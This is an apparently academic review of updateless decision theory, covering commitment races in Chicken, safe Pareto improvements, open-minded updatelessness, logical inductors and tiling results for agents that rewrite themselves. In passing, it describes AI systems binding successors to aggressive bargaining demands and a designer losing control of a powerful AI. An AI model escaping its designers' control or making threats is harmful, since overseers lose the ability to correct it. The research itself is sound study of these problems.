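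The same method works in Chicken if both players regard 3 each as fair. A player who meets a committed opponent yields with probability just under 3/4, so the opponent averages just under 3. In the $12 example, the small agent would accept the demand for $8 almost three quarters of the time.

This policy deters threats only from opponents who expect it, as Anthony DiGiovanni objected in the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published in April 2026. An opponent that knew the policy would have no reason to make a threat, but it may have committed to one earlier, when it expected to meet someone more compliant. The agenda describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource before either can check what the other has done.

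A few compliant players are enough to weaken the deterrent. Suppose one opponent in ten always yields to a committed player, and the other nine yield just under 3/4 of the time. Committing to dare then averages about 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.1, more than the 3 each player gets when both yield. If the nine yielded only 70 percent of the time, committing would average 2.92, which is less than 3, but the nine would crash more often with anyone who had already committed.

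Wei Dai, who had thought about the problem since 2009, didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed there was a structural problem he couldn't solve, and said he had only described properties a solution should have. Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic, partly because bullying is less rewarding when more agents resist it. He still treats commitment races as one of his main priorities.

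Yudkowsky had also objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information. Soto accepts that it can learn whatever it likes, but worries that it must decide in advance which of its actions will depend on what it learns, and that agents with different early beliefs will decide this differently. Two agents could check each other the way two FairBots do, but only if both start out confident enough to think about each other.

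Some people expect superintelligent agents to find a solution whether or not humans can. Soto thinks this is reasonable for tasks whose difficulty stays the same, such as beating a human at Go. Coordinating with a rival is more like beating a copy of oneself at Go, because the rival improves too. More capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share.

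The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) originally argued that an agent can easily resist an opponent's influence by not simulating the opponent before committing. Within days, its author found a possibly fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

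*Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a post of March 2026, mostly defends the general idea of deals between parties that can't communicate. The first comment on it is more relevant to Demski's problem. The commenter thinks updatelessness makes good use of coordination that already exists, as between one agent's possible selves, but doesn't create any between strangers. For that, the strangers could all start listening to the same computation, which would act as a contract:

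1. Each party decides whether to sign, based on its values but usually without knowing what the contract will tell it to do.
2. The contract takes account of who has signed and chooses a policy for all of them. It can make this choice updatelessly.
3. The parties follow the policy.

Signing is a kind of logical update, because each party lets the result of a computation change its policy. In Chicken, a contract could require both players to yield, or use a coin toss to decide which of them dares. Either contract would give each player an average payoff of 3. But Row would prefer a contract that always lets Row dare, so the players still have to agree on which contract to sign. The commenter suspects that choosing how to coordinate should be kept separate from pursuing particular goals, but only sketches the idea.

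### Making a clash less costly

Another approach lets players keep their incompatible demands and reduces the damage when they clash. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) consider players who send representatives to play for them, and ask whether the players can change the representatives' instructions so that everyone does at least as well as before, without having to predict how the representatives would have played. Such a change is called a safe Pareto improvement.

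For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could tell their delegates to hold a lottery in which each country's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. Each country keeps the same chance of getting the territory, and both avoid the harm of fighting.

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the idea to programs that read each other's code. Each program has a default, such as "always dare", and also a procedure for renegotiating:

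1. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If not, it plays its default.
2. It works out what would happen if both programs played their defaults.
3. If the result would be bad for both, as in a crash, each program names a set of better outcomes that it would accept.
4. If the sets overlap, the programs play one of the best outcomes in the overlap. Otherwise, they play their defaults.

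In Chicken, the lowest payoff a player can get in an efficient outcome is 2, by yielding to a dare. Suppose that, to avoid a crash, Row accepts any outcome that gives Column exactly 2 and Row between 2 and 4. Column accepts any outcome that gives Row exactly 2 and Column between 2 and 4. The only outcome both accept is 2 each. By the theorem, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, neither has anything to lose by accepting at least these outcomes. Each can therefore expect at least 2 where the defaults would have given it 0.

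With these payoffs, the players could average exactly 2 each by using a shared lottery in which both yield with probability 2/3 and both dare with probability 1/3. They would still crash a third of the time, and neither would do better on average than it could have by giving in. The method can't always secure more than 2 each, because if Row also accepted 3 each, a Column that would otherwise have settled for 2 and let Row have 4 would have a reason to hold out for 3.

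The theorem assumes the players can read each other's code exactly and are certain that nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their strategies or source code. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study several kinds of commitment, including promises that others can check only afterwards. They find that in some settings even deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is computationally hard.

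Players may also demand more if they expect a clash to do less harm. Suppose both know that a crash will be replaced by 2 each. Committing to dare then averages 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q, which beats the 2 from waiting whenever q is above 0. Daring is now never worse than yielding, so two players who would have yielded and received 3 each may both dare and receive 2 each. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* discusses this risk and predicts that agents will take part only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to ask for more. The agenda gives two candidate ways to state that condition but doesn't settle on either.

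Timing could matter here too. One kind of safe Pareto improvement gives an agent a surrogate goal, a new and less important concern that others can threaten instead of what it originally cared about. This arguably works only if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments.

### Revising a hasty commitment

An agent that commits early may have overlooked an important possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes that when the agent later thinks of such a possibility, it should work out what probability it ought to have given it at the start. The agent then follows the policy that would have been best under this corrected prior, as far as its earlier actions still allow.

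Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice's opponent predicts her policy and moves first. Alice expects the opponent to yield if her policy is always to dare, so she commits to that. The opponent dares anyway, and it occurs to her that some drivers dare whatever anyone else does. Let c be the probability she should have given to meeting one. With the payoffs used here, always daring averages 4(1 − c), and a policy of yielding to a dare gets 2. Insisting was the better policy only if c is below 1/2. (Macé and colleagues make a crash relatively more costly, which lowers the limit to 1/10.)

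If Alice decides that c should have been 0.6, she yields and gets 2 instead of crashing. If she decides it should have been 0.3, she keeps her commitment and crashes, because always daring would still have averaged 2.8. An agent that updates would yield in both cases.

An ordinary opponent can exploit this. If it foresees that its dare will make Alice think of reckless drivers and yield, it will dare, and she will get 2. If she had refused to reconsider, the same opponent would have yielded and she would have got 4. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy under its corrected prior and avoid such exploitation, and they would rather follow the policy.

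Open-mindedness limits the harm from a rash commitment, but it doesn't remove the reason to make one. A policy that never changes may be easier for others to simulate, so an agent racing to commit first has some reason to stay closed-minded. The example also has only one updateless player. Macé and colleagues leave open how to extend their proposal to logical uncertainty.

### What would show that such agents can coordinate

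No theorem can show that updateless agents will coordinate regardless of their initial beliefs. In Chicken, any two agents that expect a payoff of 2 from waiting, and think the other will probably yield to a commitment, will both commit and crash. A useful theorem would have to identify initial beliefs that prevent this, or assume a procedure, such as renegotiation, that lets the agents avoid the crash.

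A solution would need to cover two agents with limited computing power, different priors and different ideas of fairness, and show that they avoid a crash in nearly every case. It would also need to show that neither agent could do better by committing earlier or thinking less, since otherwise they would again have a reason to race to commit.

The renegotiation theorem comes closest to answering Demski's argument. It secures a payoff of 2 for each player in Chicken, even if they are wrong about which programs they will face. But it assumes that players can read each other's programs perfectly, and it doesn't model how long each player thinks before choosing a program. A similar result for agents that see only part of each other's code and choose when to commit would answer much of the argument.

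Researchers could also gather evidence from simulations by giving a population of agents varied early beliefs, letting each decide when to commit, and counting the crashes as the agents gain computing power. If crashes became rare, that would support Yudkowsky's view that capable agents avoid the race. A persistently high crash rate would support Soto's view.

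## Which facts the agent should set aside, and from what standpoint

Whether two updateless agents crash depends on the beliefs they start with. An agent facing a single opponent that is sure to respond to its policy has a similar problem, because it has to choose the policy using beliefs that don't yet include the proof, and those beliefs may be poor.

Scott Garrabrant argues that this makes updatelessness about logic much harder than updatelessness about observations. He sees it as a problem of delegation, in which a limited agent has to get a more powerful one to act on its behalf. The usual example is a person who designs a powerful AI system and may later lose control of it.

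In the models where updatelessness is well defined, the agent is logically omniscient, so over time it gains observations but doesn't get better at reasoning. It can choose an action in advance for each thing it might see, and its later selves only have to look up that action. An agent that is uncertain about logic gets better at reasoning as it computes. It can't choose an action in advance for every theorem it might prove, so it has to choose a program that will do the later reasoning. This means handing control to a reasoner more powerful than itself, rather than to a simple policy that it understands. To be reflectively stable, the agent needs a single centre of control that is simple enough for its early self to understand and still directs its later self.

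In the number game, the early agent can choose a reply to each number the human might write, because there are only eleven. It has more trouble if its later self might discover something the early agent never considered, such as a bug that makes this human write 9 against everyone.

Even the table for observations is easy to write only when somebody has already described how the world responds to it. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) considers an agent that chooses an action in each round and then receives an observation. With two actions and two possible observations, five rounds give 31 situations and about 2.1 billion policies. Ten rounds give 1,023 situations, and the number of policies has 308 digits. If the world can respond to the whole policy, the agent needs to know how the world responds to each possible policy. Newcomb's problem avoids this because its description includes what the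 predictor does.

### Looking for a prior

A logical inductor has no prior to go back to, and its beliefs after a short run can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues expect its first judgements to be "basically arbitrary", so it may not be worth asking what the agent would have committed to at that stage.

They also describe a problem of size. UDT averages over everything the agent might learn, so it needs a probability for each possibility. When an agent learns by computing, its whole set of beliefs changes, so its policy has to cover every such set it might come to hold. But at any moment the inductor has probabilities for only finitely many statements. A statement listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of those statements, so the inductor has no probability for it.

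In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposes extra conditions on these very long statements that would let the inductor's changes in belief count as ordinary Bayesian updates. Martín Soto suggests also requiring that an agent be as confident that something is true of any particular number as it is that it is true of every number. Demski and colleagues conjecture that conditions like these would be enough for a workable version of UDT.

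Universal inductors were an earlier attempt to supply the missing prior. Unlike an ordinary inductor, a universal inductor receives no stream of theorems. *Universal Inductors* defines it as assigning probabilities to infinite strings of bits, where each bit can stand for a mathematical statement. The probabilities are consistent at every stage, not just in the limit, so the agent can condition on theorems as a Bayesian would. Conditioning on the theorems of PA gives a logical inductor for arithmetic, and using those of ZFC gives one for set theory. The unconditioned probabilities were meant to be the beliefs of an agent that has not yet learned any mathematics, but as *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains, a powerful universal inductor already assigns high probability to the true digits of pi.

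*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) works out what an agent with such an inductor does in a mugging that depends on a distant binary digit of pi. If the digit is 0, the predictor asks the agent for $1. If the digit is 1, the predictor pays the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid if it were 0. Suppose the inductor gives the true digit a probability of 99.9 percent.

- If the digit is 1, a policy of paying is worth 0.999 × $2 − 0.001 × $1 = $1.997. The agent adopts it and collects $2.
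- If the digit is 0, the same policy is worth 0.001 × $2 − 0.999 × $1 = −$0.997. The agent refuses and loses nothing.

The agent therefore agrees to pay only when it is almost sure that it will never have to. A more careful predictor would imagine a world in which the digit is 0 and the agent's own calculations confirm it. The agent would refuse to pay in that world, so it would earn no reward in the real one.

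A world where that digit of pi is different is very hard to imagine consistently. The inductor's traders compute pi by every fast method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Some work in encrypted form, and others check their own results for errors. To change the digit, the predictor would have to falsify all these calculations and then everything connected with them, until it had altered the whole of mathematics.

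If the predictor changes only the calculations it recognises, the result depends on how the agent happens to think. Suppose the true digit is 1. An agent whose traders use obscure methods still believes the digit is 1 after the edit, so it agrees to pay and earns the reward. An agent whose traders use familiar methods comes to believe it is 0, refuses and gets nothing. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair. Nesov thought a distant digit would be easy to separate from the rest of an agent's knowledge, but this doesn't seem true of this kind of agent.

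### How far back to go

Even with a usable prior, the agent would need to know which of its past selves should choose. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* reports that Wyeth discussed this with many updateless decision theorists over a week and found no agreement. The earliest candidate is a standpoint from before the agent existed, in case somebody reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. From that standpoint, the agent would know nothing about the world except what it could work out by pure reasoning.

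A standpoint shortly after the agent starts running would include some basic facts. But then the agent could make its commitments at that moment and wouldn't need UDT. Wyeth answers that the agent can't think of every useful commitment straight away, so it has to work some out later and apply them retroactively.

Wyeth mainly objects that an agent that is updateless about logic might follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Suppose a rough early calculation gives a 50 percent chance that the humans in the number game respond to the agent's policy. Insisting on $5 then looks worth $2.50, compared with $1 for giving way. If a full calculation later puts the chance at 5 percent, insisting is worth only 25 cents. An agent that keeps to its first estimate will still insist, and will earn 75 cents less per game on average than it would by giving way.

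Macé and colleagues proposed open-minded updatelessness, which would let an agent correct some early probabilities without fully updating. Wyeth considers a simpler alternative, in which the agent uses everything it knows now to choose a policy for the future. People call this Son of EDT, because an agent that follows evidential decision theory would turn itself into something like this. Before simulating Drescher's predictor, Son of EDT would commit to taking one box, but if it had the proof from the moment it was created, it would take both. Wyeth doubts that it would do much worse than UDT except in cases close to the agent's creation.

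Son of EDT can use the mathematics it has learned by the time it makes each commitment. But if it can rewrite itself freely, it might do so as soon as it starts running, when it knows almost nothing. Wyeth would like a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is clever enough to judge them, but doesn't know of one.

A very broad prior has its own dangers. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one participant expected it to make a UDT agent obey "random imperatives from imaginary Gods". Another replied that an ordinary Bayesian could also give up apples for life if it began with a strong belief that a god would reward this after death. That seems right for beliefs that no evidence can test. If evidence counts against the god, the Bayesian will start eating apples, but the UDT agent may still try to please a god it no longer believes in.

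### The cost of ignoring a fact

In *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems* (2024), Soto argues that an agent faces the same trade-off whichever standpoint it chooses. If it lets its action depend on a fact, it can respond well to that fact, but an opponent that foresees the response may exploit the agent. Setting the fact aside means losing whatever practical use it had.

The agent can sometimes get both benefits, since one policy can pay a mugger who uses a digit of pi and still use that digit to win a bet. Soto accepts this when the agent can foresee how the digit will be useful. For example, an agent that expects a quiz host to ask for the digit can commit to computing it for the quiz and ignoring it elsewhere. The agent needs a general rule for uses it can't foresee.

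Suppose an agent gains $1 by using a certain kind of fact in ordinary situations and loses $4 by using it against opponents that have planned for it. Using such facts as a rule is worthwhile if those opponents turn up less than one time in five. Soto sees no way to choose a rule without relying on the agent's early estimate of how often they turn up.

An agent that learns everything first and then decides which facts to use can still be exploited if that decision depends on everything it has learned. In the number game, an agent that had already proved that the human writes 9 would decide to act on the proof, which is what the human counts on. An agent whose decision doesn't depend on the facts it has learned is already updateless.

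The agent also has many possible rules for which facts to ignore. With three facts, there are eight sets it could ignore. These sets can't all be ranked by how updateless they are, since ignoring only the first fact is neither more nor less updateless than ignoring only the second. A real agent can't list all the facts it might learn, so it needs a program to decide which ones to ignore. In Chicken, a crude program might reject any fact that contains the word "dare". A more careful program might run a copy of the agent's full reasoning on each fact, but that copy could itself react to a fact that the agent would do better to ignore.

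Soto and Demski hoped to combine the benefits of learning and updatelessness in a project based on logical inductors, but the project left the choice of what to update on as a free parameter. Demski and colleagues describe the resulting version of UDT as "not a very good one", and the project didn't produce a theorem about reflective stability.

Soto compares an agent that commits on its early beliefs to a gambler who always bets everything. Suppose a bet doubles the stake with probability 60 percent and otherwise loses it. Betting everything gives the highest average wealth, but the gambler has only a 0.6 percent chance of having any money left after ten rounds. More cautious gamblers last longer, and an agent that updates is similarly cautious because its best reply avoids the worst outcomes. But opponents that exploit the updating agent may gradually take most of what it has, so Soto doesn't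 know which kind of agent would last longer.

### Where to draw the line

The agent could more easily decide which facts to set aside if it could sort them by type. The simplest proposal is to update on calculations but not on observations. Soto's objection draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that there is no sharp boundary between truths that hold because of what words mean and truths that depend on the world.

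In the discussion of Soto's post, the reader who had proposed the distinction between observations and calculations didn't see why this would matter for an artificial agent. Its designer can give it a prior over possible universes and a channel for observations. Whatever arrives through the channel is an observation, and whatever the agent works out internally is a calculation. Another reader added that a coin toss would still be uncertain for someone with unlimited computing power, while a calculation has only one possible answer.

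This definition is precise, but it can treat the same fact differently depending on how the agent learns it. An agent that reads a digit of pi from a pocket calculator pays the mugger, because the digit came through the channel, but it refuses if it works out the digit itself. It could stay willing to pay by having a machine do its calculations. Soto grants that the boundary may be clear enough in practice.

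In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski separates "all-upside" cases, such as Drescher's problem, from "mixed-upside" cases, such as counterfactual mugging, where paying benefits only some of the agent's possible selves. In an all-upside case, one policy is better whatever the odds, so even an agent with a poor prior can choose it, but in a mixed-upside case the agent needs to know which odds to use. Demski suggests that an agent might need two separate mechanisms, with a stronger guarantee for the all-upside cases.

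The number game can belong to either group. Insisting on $5 can only help the agent if the human is certain to respond, but it is a gamble if the human might write 9 regardless, and the agent then needs a good estimate of the chance of a response. Drescher's problem also becomes a gamble if the predictor might not respond, but even a small chance of a response makes taking one box worthwhile, so an agent with almost any reasonable prior should do it.

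Alternatively, the agent could set aside only facts that are hard to compute. Demski asks what an agent should do if the mugger's "coin" is whether a large number is prime. Suppose the number has 100 digits, and the mugger pays $10,000 if the number is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. The table uses the standard estimate of how common primes are.

| What the agent has worked out | Chance that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
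|---|---|---|
| Only its size | 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| That it is odd | 1 in 115 | −$12 |
| That 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it | 1 in 61 | +$64 |
| That it isn't prime | 0 | −$100 |

The agent would refuse after the first two steps, agree after the third and refuse again after the last. Demski sees no natural place to stop, which is also his complaint about policy selection.

How the predictor picked the fact may matter more than how hard the fact is to work out. One commenter imagined a predictor that would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only to an agent that would pay $1 if it were not. The second prime is 3, so the agent is asked to pay. Paying is certainly a bad deal if the predictor searches for false statements to use. But if its selection process picks true statements as often as false ones, always paying earns an average of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $1 = $49.50. Demski allows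 that the agent might pay even when the particular statement is absurd.

### Using whatever the predictor keeps fixed

*Doubts about Updatelessness* offers a rule that doesn't depend on what kind of fact the agent has learned. When a predictor imagines how the agent would act in another situation, it changes some facts and keeps others the same. The agent should update on the facts that stay the same and choose a policy for the rest.

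For example, suppose the mugger again pays $2 if its bit is 1 and asks for $1 if it is 0, and the agent can first look at a hint. The hint is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and it matches the mugger's bit 75 percent of the time.

- An agent that always pays averages 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.
- An agent that pays only when the hint is 1 averages 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

The agent does better to use the hint if the predictor keeps the hint fixed while imagining the bit's other value. If the predictor imagines the hint changing along with the bit, an agent that relies on the hint will refuse in the imagined case and lose its reward. It would then do better to choose its policy before looking.

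Demski and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. The agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. On heads, the predictor asks for $10, and on tails it pays $100 to an agent that would have paid on heads. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses that actually occurred, the agent should pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. That chance is 9/10 after eight heads in eight tosses, so the agent pays, but it is 11/12 after ten heads in ten tosses, so the agent refuses.

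The predictor could instead average over all the sequences of practice tosses the agent might have seen. The reward then depends on how the agent would act after each sequence, and the agent should pay even after ten heads.

In the number game, the human considers how the agent would reply to 3, 5 or 9, so the agent should choose its policy without assuming any particular number. The human doesn't imagine different rules or different arithmetic, so the agent can use everything it knows about both. Under this rule, the agent can set aside a proof about its opponent's move without setting aside the rest of mathematics.

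The rule is hard to apply when the agent doesn't know how its opponent reasons. Finding out may require simulating the opponent, which could also reveal its move. The argument for the rule uses ordinary probability theory, so it doesn't strictly apply to logical inductors.

Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts as if it had updated unless it has a good reason not to. It has no such reason when its choice in one situation barely affects how likely other situations are or how well it does in them. They don't yet know how to build this into an agent that is uncertain about logic, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation for such an agent.

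### What the positive results assume

No method can do well in every conceivable world, and Diffractor thinks this explains why research on UDT made so little progress for a decade. The proposed remedy is to consider only worlds with enough structure for the agent to learn who can predict it and which commitments benefit it.

The same posts distinguish observations the agent can plan for, such as rain, from those it can't. To choose a plan, the agent needs estimates, such as how much its conduct in a war would affect the chance of war. Those estimates come from calculations whose results it didn't plan for. If it adds a row to its table for every possible estimate, it needs further estimates to fill in the new rows. Some facts must therefore influence the agent before it has a policy for them. Diffractor concludes that agents will have to "learn how to act like we aren't learning".

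The UDT1.01 algorithm is an attempt to do this. If an agent replaces a small part of its existing way of responding to a situation, then by its own estimates UDT1.01 is at least as good a replacement as any other method. Diffractor compares this to finding that the best small change to any meal is to add salt, which would make the ideal meal a giant cube of salt.

The result needs assumptions that Diffractor considers worryingly strong, and the algorithm doesn't work if one simply plugs in a logical inductor. Soto, describing Diffractor's unpublished results, says the results depend on the assumption that the world contains few facts that are harmful to learn. That assumption rules out worlds where the agent often meets opponents like the human in the number game. Diffractor planned to present the algorithm in the eighth of ten posts, but by December 2025 the sequence listed only five.

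Demski and colleagues study when an agent trusts its later self enough not to rewrite it. They want results that satisfy what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff call the Vingean principle, under which the earlier self need not be able to predict the later one's exact actions. Their theorem for UDT 1.1 doesn't meet this standard, because the agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation.

Their first theorem for UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time, assumes that the agent never gets stuck with a set of responses that it could improve only by changing several together. They find this unsatisfying too, because it largely assumes that the agent's decisions are good. In a further theorem, the agent reasons about how its later self decides, supposing that it could rewrite itself now to force a certain later action.

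1. By a fairness assumption, rewriting itself is worth the same as pretending to do so, given that the later self takes that action anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an action now and an action later.
3. The agent assumes that it can do at least as well if its later self works out its own part of the best combination.
4. By a coordination assumption, that part is also what the later self would choose by following UDT.
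5. The agent knows that its later self follows UDT, so some ordinary action now is worth at least as much as the rewrite.

Step 3 makes a strong assumption about the agent's logical knowledge. Suppose the agent values two later actions at $8 and $5. Its procedure will choose the first, but it hasn't yet worked this out and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of the second. It then values leaving the choice to its later self at 0.7 × $8 + 0.3 × $5 = $7.10, so it would rather force the first action and get $8. The theorem rules this out by requiring the agent to value the later choice at $8 or more, even if it doesn't know which action it will choose.

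Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent must also have probabilities about its own probabilities, which no practical method yet provides, and each rewrite can change only one response. The theorem therefore shows how an agent could trust a later self whose actions it can't predict, but it doesn't cover an agent with poor early beliefs about logic.

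An undated follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes step 3. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most some amount ε, it expects to gain at most ε by rewriting itself. In the example, ε is 90 cents. Over many rounds, a learning agent's average error can shrink to zero, but only under further conditions. One version of this result assumes that the agent's action in one situation is independent of its action in another. A second version drops this assumption but requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions. An agent that meets Drescher's predictor only once can't do that, so it has to rely on the beliefs it already has.
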